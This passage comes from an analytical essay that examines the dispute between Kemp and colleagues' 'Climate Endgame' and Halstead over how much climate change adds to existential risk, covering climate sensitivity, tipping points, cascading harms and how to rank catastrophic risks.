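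The other reason contains a mistake that Halstead complained about. Kemp and colleagues write that plausibly higher economic growth could make RCP8.5 "35% more likely". Their source, a 2018 study by Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus, instead estimates a probability of more than 35% that the world will exceed RCP8.5. Kemp states this correctly in his 2023 chapter. The study combined an expert survey with econometric modelling and estimated average growth of 2.1% a year over the century, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

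Halstead is right about the citation, but the mistake made the case for worrying look weaker. If RCP8.5 had a 2% chance, making it 35% more likely would raise that only to 2.7%. The correct figure is far more alarming, but it is very hard to believe in 2026, now that emissions growth has slowed and the scenario designers have dropped RCP8.5.

### How sensitive is the climate?

Even if we knew future emissions exactly, we would not know the warming. For carbon dioxide alone, a standard approximation is:

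eventual warming = climate sensitivity × log₂(concentration / 280 ppm)

The preindustrial CO2 concentration was about 280 ppm, so 700 ppm represents 1.32 doublings (log₂(700/280)). The eventual warming would be about 4°C if the sensitivity is 3°C per doubling, and about 6°C if it is 4.5°C.

These are not temperatures for 2100. The oceans take centuries to warm fully, so if the concentration reached 700 ppm late this century, much of the warming would still be to come. It is easy to slip up here, and Kemp seems to do so in his 2023 chapter. He cites Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman for a roughly 10% chance of exceeding 6°C "by the end of the century" at 700 ppm. Their figure is for eventual warming. (He does add that newer research on sensitivity would lower it slightly.)

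Halstead's other complaint about citations is that "Climate Endgame" credits the IPCC with an 18% probability that sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C. The IPCC's sixth assessment gives a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C (at least 66% probability) and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C (at least 90%). If the remaining probability is split evenly between the two ends, the chance of a sensitivity above 4°C is at most 17%, and the chance of one above 5°C is at most 5%. The chance of exceeding 4.5°C must then be below 17%, and 10% would be a reasonable guess.

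The 18% probably comes from a 2020 assessment by Steven Sherwood and colleagues, which the IPCC relied on heavily. They put the chance of exceeding 4.5°C at about 6% in their main calculation and at up to 18% under their most pessimistic alternative assumptions. So Halstead is right again, and this time the mistake does exaggerate the danger. Kemp's chapter repeats the mistake by presenting the 18% as an implication of the IPCC's new findings. But even a 6% chance is far from negligible when the outcome is 50% more warming than the best estimate implies.

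Research published in 2025 did not rule out this tail. Gunnar Myhre and colleagues compared climate models with satellite measurements of the Earth's energy imbalance, which is the energy the planet absorbs minus the energy it sends back to space. The imbalance has grown quickly since 2001, and models with low sensitivity reproduce the trend poorly. This makes the mildest outcomes less likely but is weaker evidence about the most extreme ones. James Hansen and colleagues argued for a sensitivity of about 4.5°C, on the grounds that air pollution had been hiding more of the warming than most scientists thought. Their estimate is well above the IPCC's, and if it is right, every scenario will be considerably hotter than the projections above.

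### Feedbacks

Kemp and colleagues stress that warming depends on how the Earth responds as well as on how much people emit. Thawing permafrost, burning forests and weaker natural carbon sinks could all raise greenhouse gas concentrations further, and models often omit these feedbacks. Projections for different emissions scenarios also overlap. The hottest quarter of models show substantially more warming under SSP3-7.0, which the paper calls "middle-of-the-road" (a label usually used for SSP2), than the coolest quarter show under SSP5-8.5.

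The most dramatic example in "Climate Endgame" is the loss of low clouds at about 1,200 ppm of carbon dioxide, which would add 8°C of warming. The paper says the concentration could approach that level by the end of the century. That was accurate at the time, since SSP5-8.5 reaches roughly 1,100 ppm by 2100. But modellers have since abandoned that scenario, which strengthens Halstead's case for dismissing the danger, at least for this century. Kemp later described the cloud study as "one basic model", which is more cautious than the paper was.

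In 2018 Will Steffen and colleagues, several of whom later co-wrote "Climate Endgame", proposed the broader idea of a "Hothouse Earth", in which warming of around 2°C might set off a series of feedbacks that would carry the planet to a much hotter state and keep it there for thousands of years. "Climate Endgame" treats this as a very worst case, calls such effects largely speculative and allows that other feedbacks might dampen them. Halstead's case against runaway feedbacks addresses a stronger claim, because a hothouse could be several degrees hotter than today and disastrous for agriculture but still habitable.

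How much thawing permafrost adds to warming depends heavily on how fast it releases its carbon. A reader of Halstead's forum post noticed that his figure of 1 trillion tonnes of carbon in permafrost covered only the top three metres of soil. The paper he cited put the total at 1.73 to 1.98 trillion tonnes, comparable to all the carbon in recoverable fossil fuels. The reader also wanted him to consider an abrupt release of methane. Halstead agreed that many tipping points are missing from the IPCC's models.

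Most of the carbon would stay in the ground this century, so the larger total matters less over that period than it seems to. The IPCC's sixth assessment expects thawing permafrost to release between 3 and 41 billion tonnes of carbon as carbon dioxide by 2100 for each degree of warming. At 3°C, the upper figure equals about twelve years of fossil fuel emissions at today's rate. A release that large would make the climate targets harder to meet, but it would not raise a medium scenario to the level of RCP8.5.

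Many other tipping points would do great damage while adding little to global temperature. Kemp cites an assessment that found 6 of 16 tipping elements would probably tip at 1.5°C to 2°C of warming. These include the death of low-latitude coral reefs and the slow loss of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets. Halstead also worries about West Antarctica and thinks its collapse could raise sea levels by around 5 metres in 100 years.

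Halstead already suspected that the models' 1–5% chance of the Atlantic overturning circulation collapsing at 4°C was too low. Two studies from 2025 point in different directions. Jonathan Baker and colleagues simulated extreme warming and extreme inputs of fresh water in 34 climate models, and found that winds over the Southern Ocean kept a weakened circulation going in all of them. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues looked at the smaller set of models with runs extending well beyond 2100. The deep northern part of the circulation shut down in 70% of runs with high emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low emissions, mostly after 2100.

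The studies define collapse differently, and their percentages are shares of a few model runs, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities. But together they make the 1–5% figure look unreliable. The second study also supports Kemp and colleagues' complaint about the habit of ending projections in 2100, since temperatures would still be rising then under current policies.

### Has research neglected high warming?

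The main evidence for neglect comes from Florian Jehn and colleagues, including Kemp. They used a computer search to count how often the IPCC's reports mentioned different amounts of warming, then compared those counts with how likely each amount was. According to Kemp's summary, fewer than 10% of the mentions in the assessment reports were of 3°C or more, and coverage of extreme warming declined from one assessment to the next. He contrasts this with a *Nature* survey in which over 60% of the IPCC authors who responded expected at least 3°C by the end of the century.

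Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie counted mentions of scenarios instead of temperatures and got the opposite result. In the IPCC's two most recent reports on impacts, RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 were mentioned by far the most. Pielke also estimated from a Google Scholar search that researchers were publishing about 20 studies a day using these scenarios in 2022. He wrote that "catastrophic climate scenarios are not being neglected." Halstead likewise describes the literature on the impacts of warming up to 4.4°C as "rich and voluminous", though he says that work on higher temperatures has been sparse.

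Both counts can be right, because they measure different things. The scenario count includes a study of wheat yields under RCP8.5 even if the study never mentions 4°C, and even if its projections end in 2050, when warming in that scenario is still below 3°C. In Jehn's count, a sentence about the Paris Agreement adds to the total for 1.5°C or 2°C whether or not it reports any research on those temperatures. Jehn's method therefore probably makes high warming look more neglected than it is, while the scenario count probably overstates how much attention it gets.

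In their reply, Kemp, Xu and colleagues argue that counting scenarios is "not a good proxy for catastrophic climate risk assessment". A scenario specifies human emissions, not whether researchers study what happens if harvests fail, a banking crisis follows and two governments collapse in the same year. I think their argument succeeds, but they also concede a good deal by shifting the claim of neglect from high temperatures toward catastrophe. Nigel Arnell had drawn much the same distinction in his comment on the original paper.

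The narrower claim is harder for Halstead to dismiss, because research on how impacts combine is scarce even at 3°C, and that much warming is much more likely than warming above 4.4°C. He puts the chance of exceeding 4.4°C below 1%, given likely trends in policy, so he can reasonably say that the scarcity of research on it matters less now.

The letter also objected to using worst cases to motivate the public. Pielke disputes the example of nuclear winter, citing the historian Lawrence Badash, who found that the Reagan administration co-opted the idea and claimed that its arms buildup was preventing the disaster. Kemp and colleagues replied that the research had strengthened grassroots and multilateral efforts at disarmament. Both could be true, since a movement can gain supporters without changing the policy of the government it opposes. Pielke does see a place for exploratory research on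 scenarios that now look implausible, so he objects less to the proposed research than to the reasons Kemp and colleagues gave for it.

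## Do cascades and deep uncertainty undermine the low estimates?

Halstead mostly estimates the effects of heat, crop failure, flooding and war one at a time. Some critics think this must understate the risk, because it leaves out what happens when several things go wrong together. If they are right, his total could be too low even if each separate estimate is correct.

### The objection

Kemp and colleagues start their argument by defining risk in terms of four determinants: hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. A drought, for example, is a hazard. Farmers in the affected area are exposed to it, and they are more vulnerable if they have no savings or stored grain. Their government might respond by importing food, or by seizing a neighbour's water.

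The same hazard can therefore have very different results. Kemp gives the example of Caracol, a Mayan city-state that went through two similar droughts. It survived one with few signs of breakdown, but the other coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. The main difference seems to have been that war and inequality were already dividing the city when that drought came.

The next premise is that the determinants interact. A response to one harm can create another hazard, and each shock can leave people more vulnerable to later ones. Adding up separate impacts would miss these effects and could greatly underestimate the total harm.

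It could also be smaller, because some interactions reduce harm. Trade and migration can both relieve a local famine, and the diagram of a global cascade in "Climate Endgame" includes dampening links as well as amplifying ones. Even where the links amplify, their strength matters a great deal. Suppose that each round of harm causes another round *g* times as large:

total harm = initial harm ÷ (1 − *g*)

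If each round of harm causes *g* times as much harm in the next round, a *g* of 0.1 adds only 11% to the initial harm. If *g* is 0.9, the total is ten times the initial harm, and if it is 1 or more, the harm keeps growing until something else stops it. Real societies are not this simple, but the example shows why estimating a risk requires knowing how strong a feedback is, as well as that it exists.

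### Kemp's scenario

Kemp illustrates the objection with a story set in 2075. The world has warmed by 4°C, because climate sensitivity and machine learning's energy use were both higher than expected. After a hurricane hits New York, NATO starts spraying aerosols into the stratosphere to cool the planet. This worsens international tensions, and a nuclear war breaks out.

The nuclear winter that follows disables the spraying system. A few billion people survive, but they face 4.5°C of warming within decades. Fish stocks are badly depleted, new diseases spread from animals, and a modified smallpox virus has escaped from a laboratory that its staff evacuated before the war. The survivors cannot restart the spraying or rebuild industry, partly because earlier generations have burned the easily accessible fossil fuels, and the last human dies near Dunedin, New Zealand.

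Kemp calls the story speculative. A specific story with this many steps is very unlikely. Eight steps with a 50% chance each would all happen only 1 time in 256, and several of these steps are far less likely than that 50%. But the total risk includes every other story that ends the same way, so the total could still be high even though this story is unlikely.

Kemp's scenario does show why direct and indirect risks are hard to add up. The nuclear war is an indirect harm, and the heat and crop failures afterwards are direct harms. Halstead estimated direct harm mainly for a world that still has trade, working governments and modern farming. To include Kemp's scenario, he would need to estimate how much harm the same heat would do to the war's survivors.

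Kemp concludes that "no single hazard is an existential risk", since a more equal and cooperative society might have survived the same conditions. This is a sensible warning about causes, but one can still ask how much climate change adds to the total risk. Doctors can estimate how many deaths smoking causes even though smoking interacts with diet, genes and asbestos.

### The exchange on the forum

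Kemp does not appear to have replied to Halstead in print. The fullest argument about cascades took place in the comments when Halstead posted *Climate Change & Longtermism* on the Effective Altruism Forum. His main critics there were Gideon Futerman and a pseudonymous commenter, A.C. Skraeling, neither of whom spoke for Kemp and his co-authors.

Futerman asked why the report did not mention systemic or cascading risks, or cite much of the research on them. Halstead replied that the report discussed cascades implicitly, and that treating them separately would not change his conclusions. He also rejected what he called the "everything is connected" idea that mild climatic changes could bring down society. Skraeling objected that this was a caricature of complex systems theory. It was, because a complex system can be robust as well as fragile.

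Halstead's main defence was that every climate harm is either direct or indirect, so anyone who had assessed both kinds correctly had assessed the whole risk. Skraeling answered that one could just as well sort phenomena by whether their names had an odd or even number of letters. Halstead accepted the comparison and said that if he sorted viruses that way and got the risk right for each group, he would still have assessed the risk from viruses.

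That is true, but the hard part is estimating the risk from each group correctly. If a virus whose name has an odd number of letters weakened people's resistance to one whose name has an even number, a researcher who studied each group alone would underestimate the danger. A complete classification includes such joint harms, but researchers still have to estimate them.

Halstead then asked which causal path he had missed. The question was reasonable, because nobody can correct an estimate for an unspecified omission. One answer is solar geoengineering, which drives Kemp's scenario. When Halstead posted the report, he was still revising a section on geoengineering for a later version.

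Futerman offered a different scenario, in which countries adapt to warming with sea walls and other defences that are expensive to maintain, while farming becomes concentrated in a few regions. A disaster strikes one of those regions, and governments divert money from the defences to deal with unrest. An engineered pandemic then kills 1% of the world's population during a major drought. A war over water begins, the Indian government collapses, and after China cuts off the source of the Brahmaputra, someone sets off a tactical nuclear weapon. By this point the world economy is too weak to maintain the defences, so each new climate shock does more damage.

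Futerman's story stopped short of extinction, and Futerman said it was probably not even the most plausible of thousands of possible stories. The story meets Halstead's request for an example, but it doesn't show that the missing risk is large. Some of its links are also weak. In particular, the pandemic depends on climate change increasing the number of people who want to kill everyone, and Futerman gave no evidence that it would.

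His criticism of the war model is stronger. Futerman pointed out that Ord's focus on new technology, which Halstead adopted, makes sense if one hazard kills nearly everyone. But if civilization collapses first and the survivors die out slowly, lesser hazards become much more important. Halstead replied that climate change would not be a large barrier to recovery at plausible levels of warming, and cited the estimate that 4°C would cost about 5% of GDP. But that estimate assumes a working world economy, so it is of little use for judging how people would fare if they had to rebuild without one.

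In another exchange, Halstead argued that Futerman's reasoning would also make mispriced water, bad monetary policy, housing regulation and many other problems serious cascading risks, so doom would be almost certain. But near-certain doom doesn't follow. He named 11 such problems and considered a risk of 0.01 to 1 percentage point from each. Even if these risks simply add up, the total is between about 0.1 and 11 percentage points, which would be alarming at the top of the range but far from certain doom.

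He had a better argument from history. The world was poorer and less able to adapt in 1980, yet weather disasters did not set off a global collapse. Deaths from such disasters have also fallen greatly over the past century. Futerman replied that the highly connected modern economy is too young to provide a long record. If the chance of a global cascade were 5% per century, there would be a 98% chance of seeing none in 40 years. So the record is evidence against the idea that ordinary droughts and storms easily cause a global collapse, but we can't use it to tell a 5% risk from a tiny one.

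### How much would climate change have to add?

A worked example makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose that causes other than climate change have a 5% chance of making civilization collapse, and that a collapsed civilization has a 10% chance of never recovering. Both numbers are invented. The chance of permanent collapse is then 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. Now suppose that climate change raises both numbers by the same relative amount:

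| Relative increase in both chances | Chance of permanent collapse | Added by climate change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500% | – |
| 0.1% | 0.501% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 0.510% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.605% | About 1 in 1,000 |

In the bottom row, climate change raises each probability by a relative 10%, so the chance of collapse rises from 5% to 5.5% and the chance of failing to recover rises from 10% to 11%. Few people could notice such a difference by thinking about scenarios, yet it produces a risk 100 times Halstead's best guess. The same starting probabilities would give his figure only if climate change raised each by just a thousandth of its value.

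The effect of interaction also depends on the starting probabilities. If collapse and failure to recover each had a 1% chance, raising both by a tenth would add only about 1 in 48,000 to the existential risk. Someone confident that civilization would recover from almost anything can therefore accept that risks interact strongly and still believe that the existential risk is low.

When Halstead asked Futerman for his own estimate, Futerman said that climate change raised total existential risk by somewhere between less than 0.01 and 2 percentage points, though he had little confidence in such numbers. The bottom of this range is below Halstead's ceiling of 1 in 1,000. The top is hard to reach because, with the inputs in the table, climate change would have to more than double both chances.

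### Evidence on the multiplier

Research on conflict provides some of the most relevant data. Halstead reports that researchers agree climate has so far been a much weaker cause of civil conflict than poverty or weak states, but disagree strongly about the future. Kemp likewise writes that climate change can trigger or worsen conflict where governance is weak or ethnic divisions are deep, and that nobody knows how the relationship might change at higher temperatures. Katharine Mach and colleagues (2019) surveyed 11 experts, whose best estimates of the share of armed conflict risk influenced by climate over the previous century ranged from 3% to 20%.

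Putting these percentages straight into the table would be a mistake, because many of the studies count any conflict between a government and its citizens that kills more than 25 people, and very few such conflicts could threaten world civilization. If warming caused 50% more civil conflict, and civil conflict accounted for 2% of the chance of global collapse (another invented number), warming would raise the chance of collapse by 1% through this route. The 50% has some empirical support, but there is very little evidence about the 2%.

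Richards, Lupton and Allwood (2021), in *Re-framing the threat of global warming*, tried to map the route from climate change through food shortages to collapse. Because there has been no modern global collapse to study, they looked for evidence on deaths, conflict and emigration, which might contribute to one. They diagrammed the causal links they found in 41 studies. They describe knowledge of how climate change could cause collapse as "underdeveloped", which supports Kemp's complaint about neglect better than it supports any estimate of the risk.

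Richards's later thesis, *Reframing global warming for better risk management*, finds thousands of feedback loops in a map of this kind. Loops multiply very quickly in any dense network. Eight factors that all affect one another form 16,064 different loops, however weak the effects are, so the count alone doesn't show how dangerous the feedbacks are. The map can help researchers find paths they might overlook, but to estimate the multiplier they would still have to measure how strong the links are, including the dampening ones.

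In 2021, SJ Beard and colleagues, including Kemp, proposed a broader framework for assessing the risk. They describe a possible "global systems death spiral", in which failing ecosystems damage societies, which then damage ecosystems further. The paper does not estimate the probability of this spiral. Halstead objects that the framework relies on planetary boundaries, a controversial set of proposed limits on human pressure on the Earth, and ignores research suggesting the world will not run out of phosphorus or soil. If he is right, some of the proposed links are weaker than the paper suggests.

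Recent work has not settled the matter. The March 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* says that the IPCC's narrower range for climate sensitivity suggests a lower likelihood of global catastrophe, but that substantial uncertainty remains about methane from permafrost and about tipping points. These points concern how bad the hazard might become and leave open how a society already weakened by war or disease would cope.

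The evidence therefore doesn't justify much confidence that the multiplier is 0.1% rather than 1%. A multiplier of 10% is harder to believe, since it requires climate change to have a noticeable effect on whatever else might destroy civilization, but nobody has good grounds for ruling it out.

### Is it worth giving a number?

Kemp calls Ord's use of a precise figure "largely baseless". He points out that even the best forecasters of geopolitical events have little accuracy more than a year ahead, and that they answer much clearer questions than whether humanity will lose its long-term potential. He would say that nobody knows whether ecological breakdown could lead to extinction, and adds that the same is true of every other suspected cause.

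Halstead agrees that his estimate of indirect risk is very unreliable. He warns that numbers can create false precision and anchor readers to a bad model, and that many of his inputs have essentially no research behind them. He gives a number anyway because it shows where people disagree and helps them choose between problems. People who refuse to quantify still judge what matters most, but their judgements are harder for others to check.

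He has a good case. A critic can see from his model that he left out conflict between the United States and China, and can calculate how much that might matter. A critic could not do this with a statement that the risk was "fairly low". Kemp's evidence about forecasting is a reason to distrust his estimate, but it doesn't show whether the true risk is higher or lower.

Deep uncertainty does make it harder to defend a single low number. Suppose Halstead thought there was a 90% chance that the risk was 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it was 1 in 1,000. The average would be about 1 in 9,000, over ten times his best guess, and almost all of it would come from the possibility he considers unlikely. Anyone using expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability, should use the average. Readers would therefore learn more from a range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 than from the best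 guess alone.

Futerman also accused Halstead of a double standard: demanding well-evidenced paths to catastrophe from climate change while accepting speculative forecasts about AI and pandemics. In his summary, Halstead cites forecasts from the website Metaculus of an 8% chance of thermonuclear war by 2070 and about a 7% chance that synthetic biology will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. If forecasts are unreliable more than a year ahead, these are unreliable too. Halstead replied that after about half an hour of reading about gene synthesis he could see how it posed a major global risk, whereas after six years of studying climate change he still struggled to see how it did. But a path that is easy to imagine is not necessarily likely, and cascades are hard to imagine almost by definition.

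### Choosing between risks

"Climate Endgame" suggests deciding without probabilities by using minimax, which ranks policies by their worst outcomes. This rule can help with a choice such as whether to spray aerosols, where the worst outcomes of the options may differ. But it can't help a government choose between preventing climate catastrophe and preventing pandemics, because under either policy the worst remaining outcome is extinction from another cause, so minimax ranks them equally.

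Kemp and colleagues also mention ranking decisions by a weighted sum of their best and worst outcomes. If the worst outcome of every decision is extinction, the ranking depends only on the best outcomes, which is a strange way to choose between safety measures. To compare risks that could all end in extinction, people need at least a rough idea of which are more likely and how much they can reduce each one.

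Halstead asks where an extra dollar or hour of work would do the most good, given what others already do. He prioritises AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war over climate change partly because he thinks they are more dangerous and partly because they are more neglected. By his count, society spends about $1 trillion a year on climate change, including $10 billion from philanthropists. His first comparison exaggerated the neglect of the other risks, and he agreed to amend it after a reader pointed out that governments had spent billions on biodefence and that two large funders were giving hundreds of millions a year to reduce catastrophic risks.

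The ranking is more secure for some risks than for others. Climate change would remain well behind AI and engineered pandemics on Ord's figures, even at 1 in 1,000. But Ord's estimate for nuclear war is also 1 in 1,000. If climate change raises the chances of collapse and failed recovery as much as the bottom row of the table assumes, it is about as dangerous as nuclear war on these numbers, and the case for putting nuclear war first has to be that it is more neglected. Kemp would reject Ord's other figures too, which would make the whole comparison much less certain.

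None of this means society should spend less on climate change. Halstead wants governments and companies to spend more, and he helped set up a climate fund at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors. If the next $10 million would reduce existential risk ten times as much when spent on preventing pandemics as on climate change, a donor who cares only about existential risk should give it to pandemic prevention. A government can afford both, and it has many other reasons to cut emissions, such as preventing floods in Asia and deaths from air pollution.

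Kemp relies on those other reasons. He argues that cleaner air and better health make most emissions cuts worthwhile even without counting the warming they avoid. He would also rather tackle causes that several risks share, such as inequality and the political power of industries that profit from dangerous products, than rank individual hazards. If catastrophes come from cascades, this could be a good strategy, because a less fragile society would be safer from all of them. But a donor deciding between that work and vaccine research would still have to guess how much each reduces the risk.
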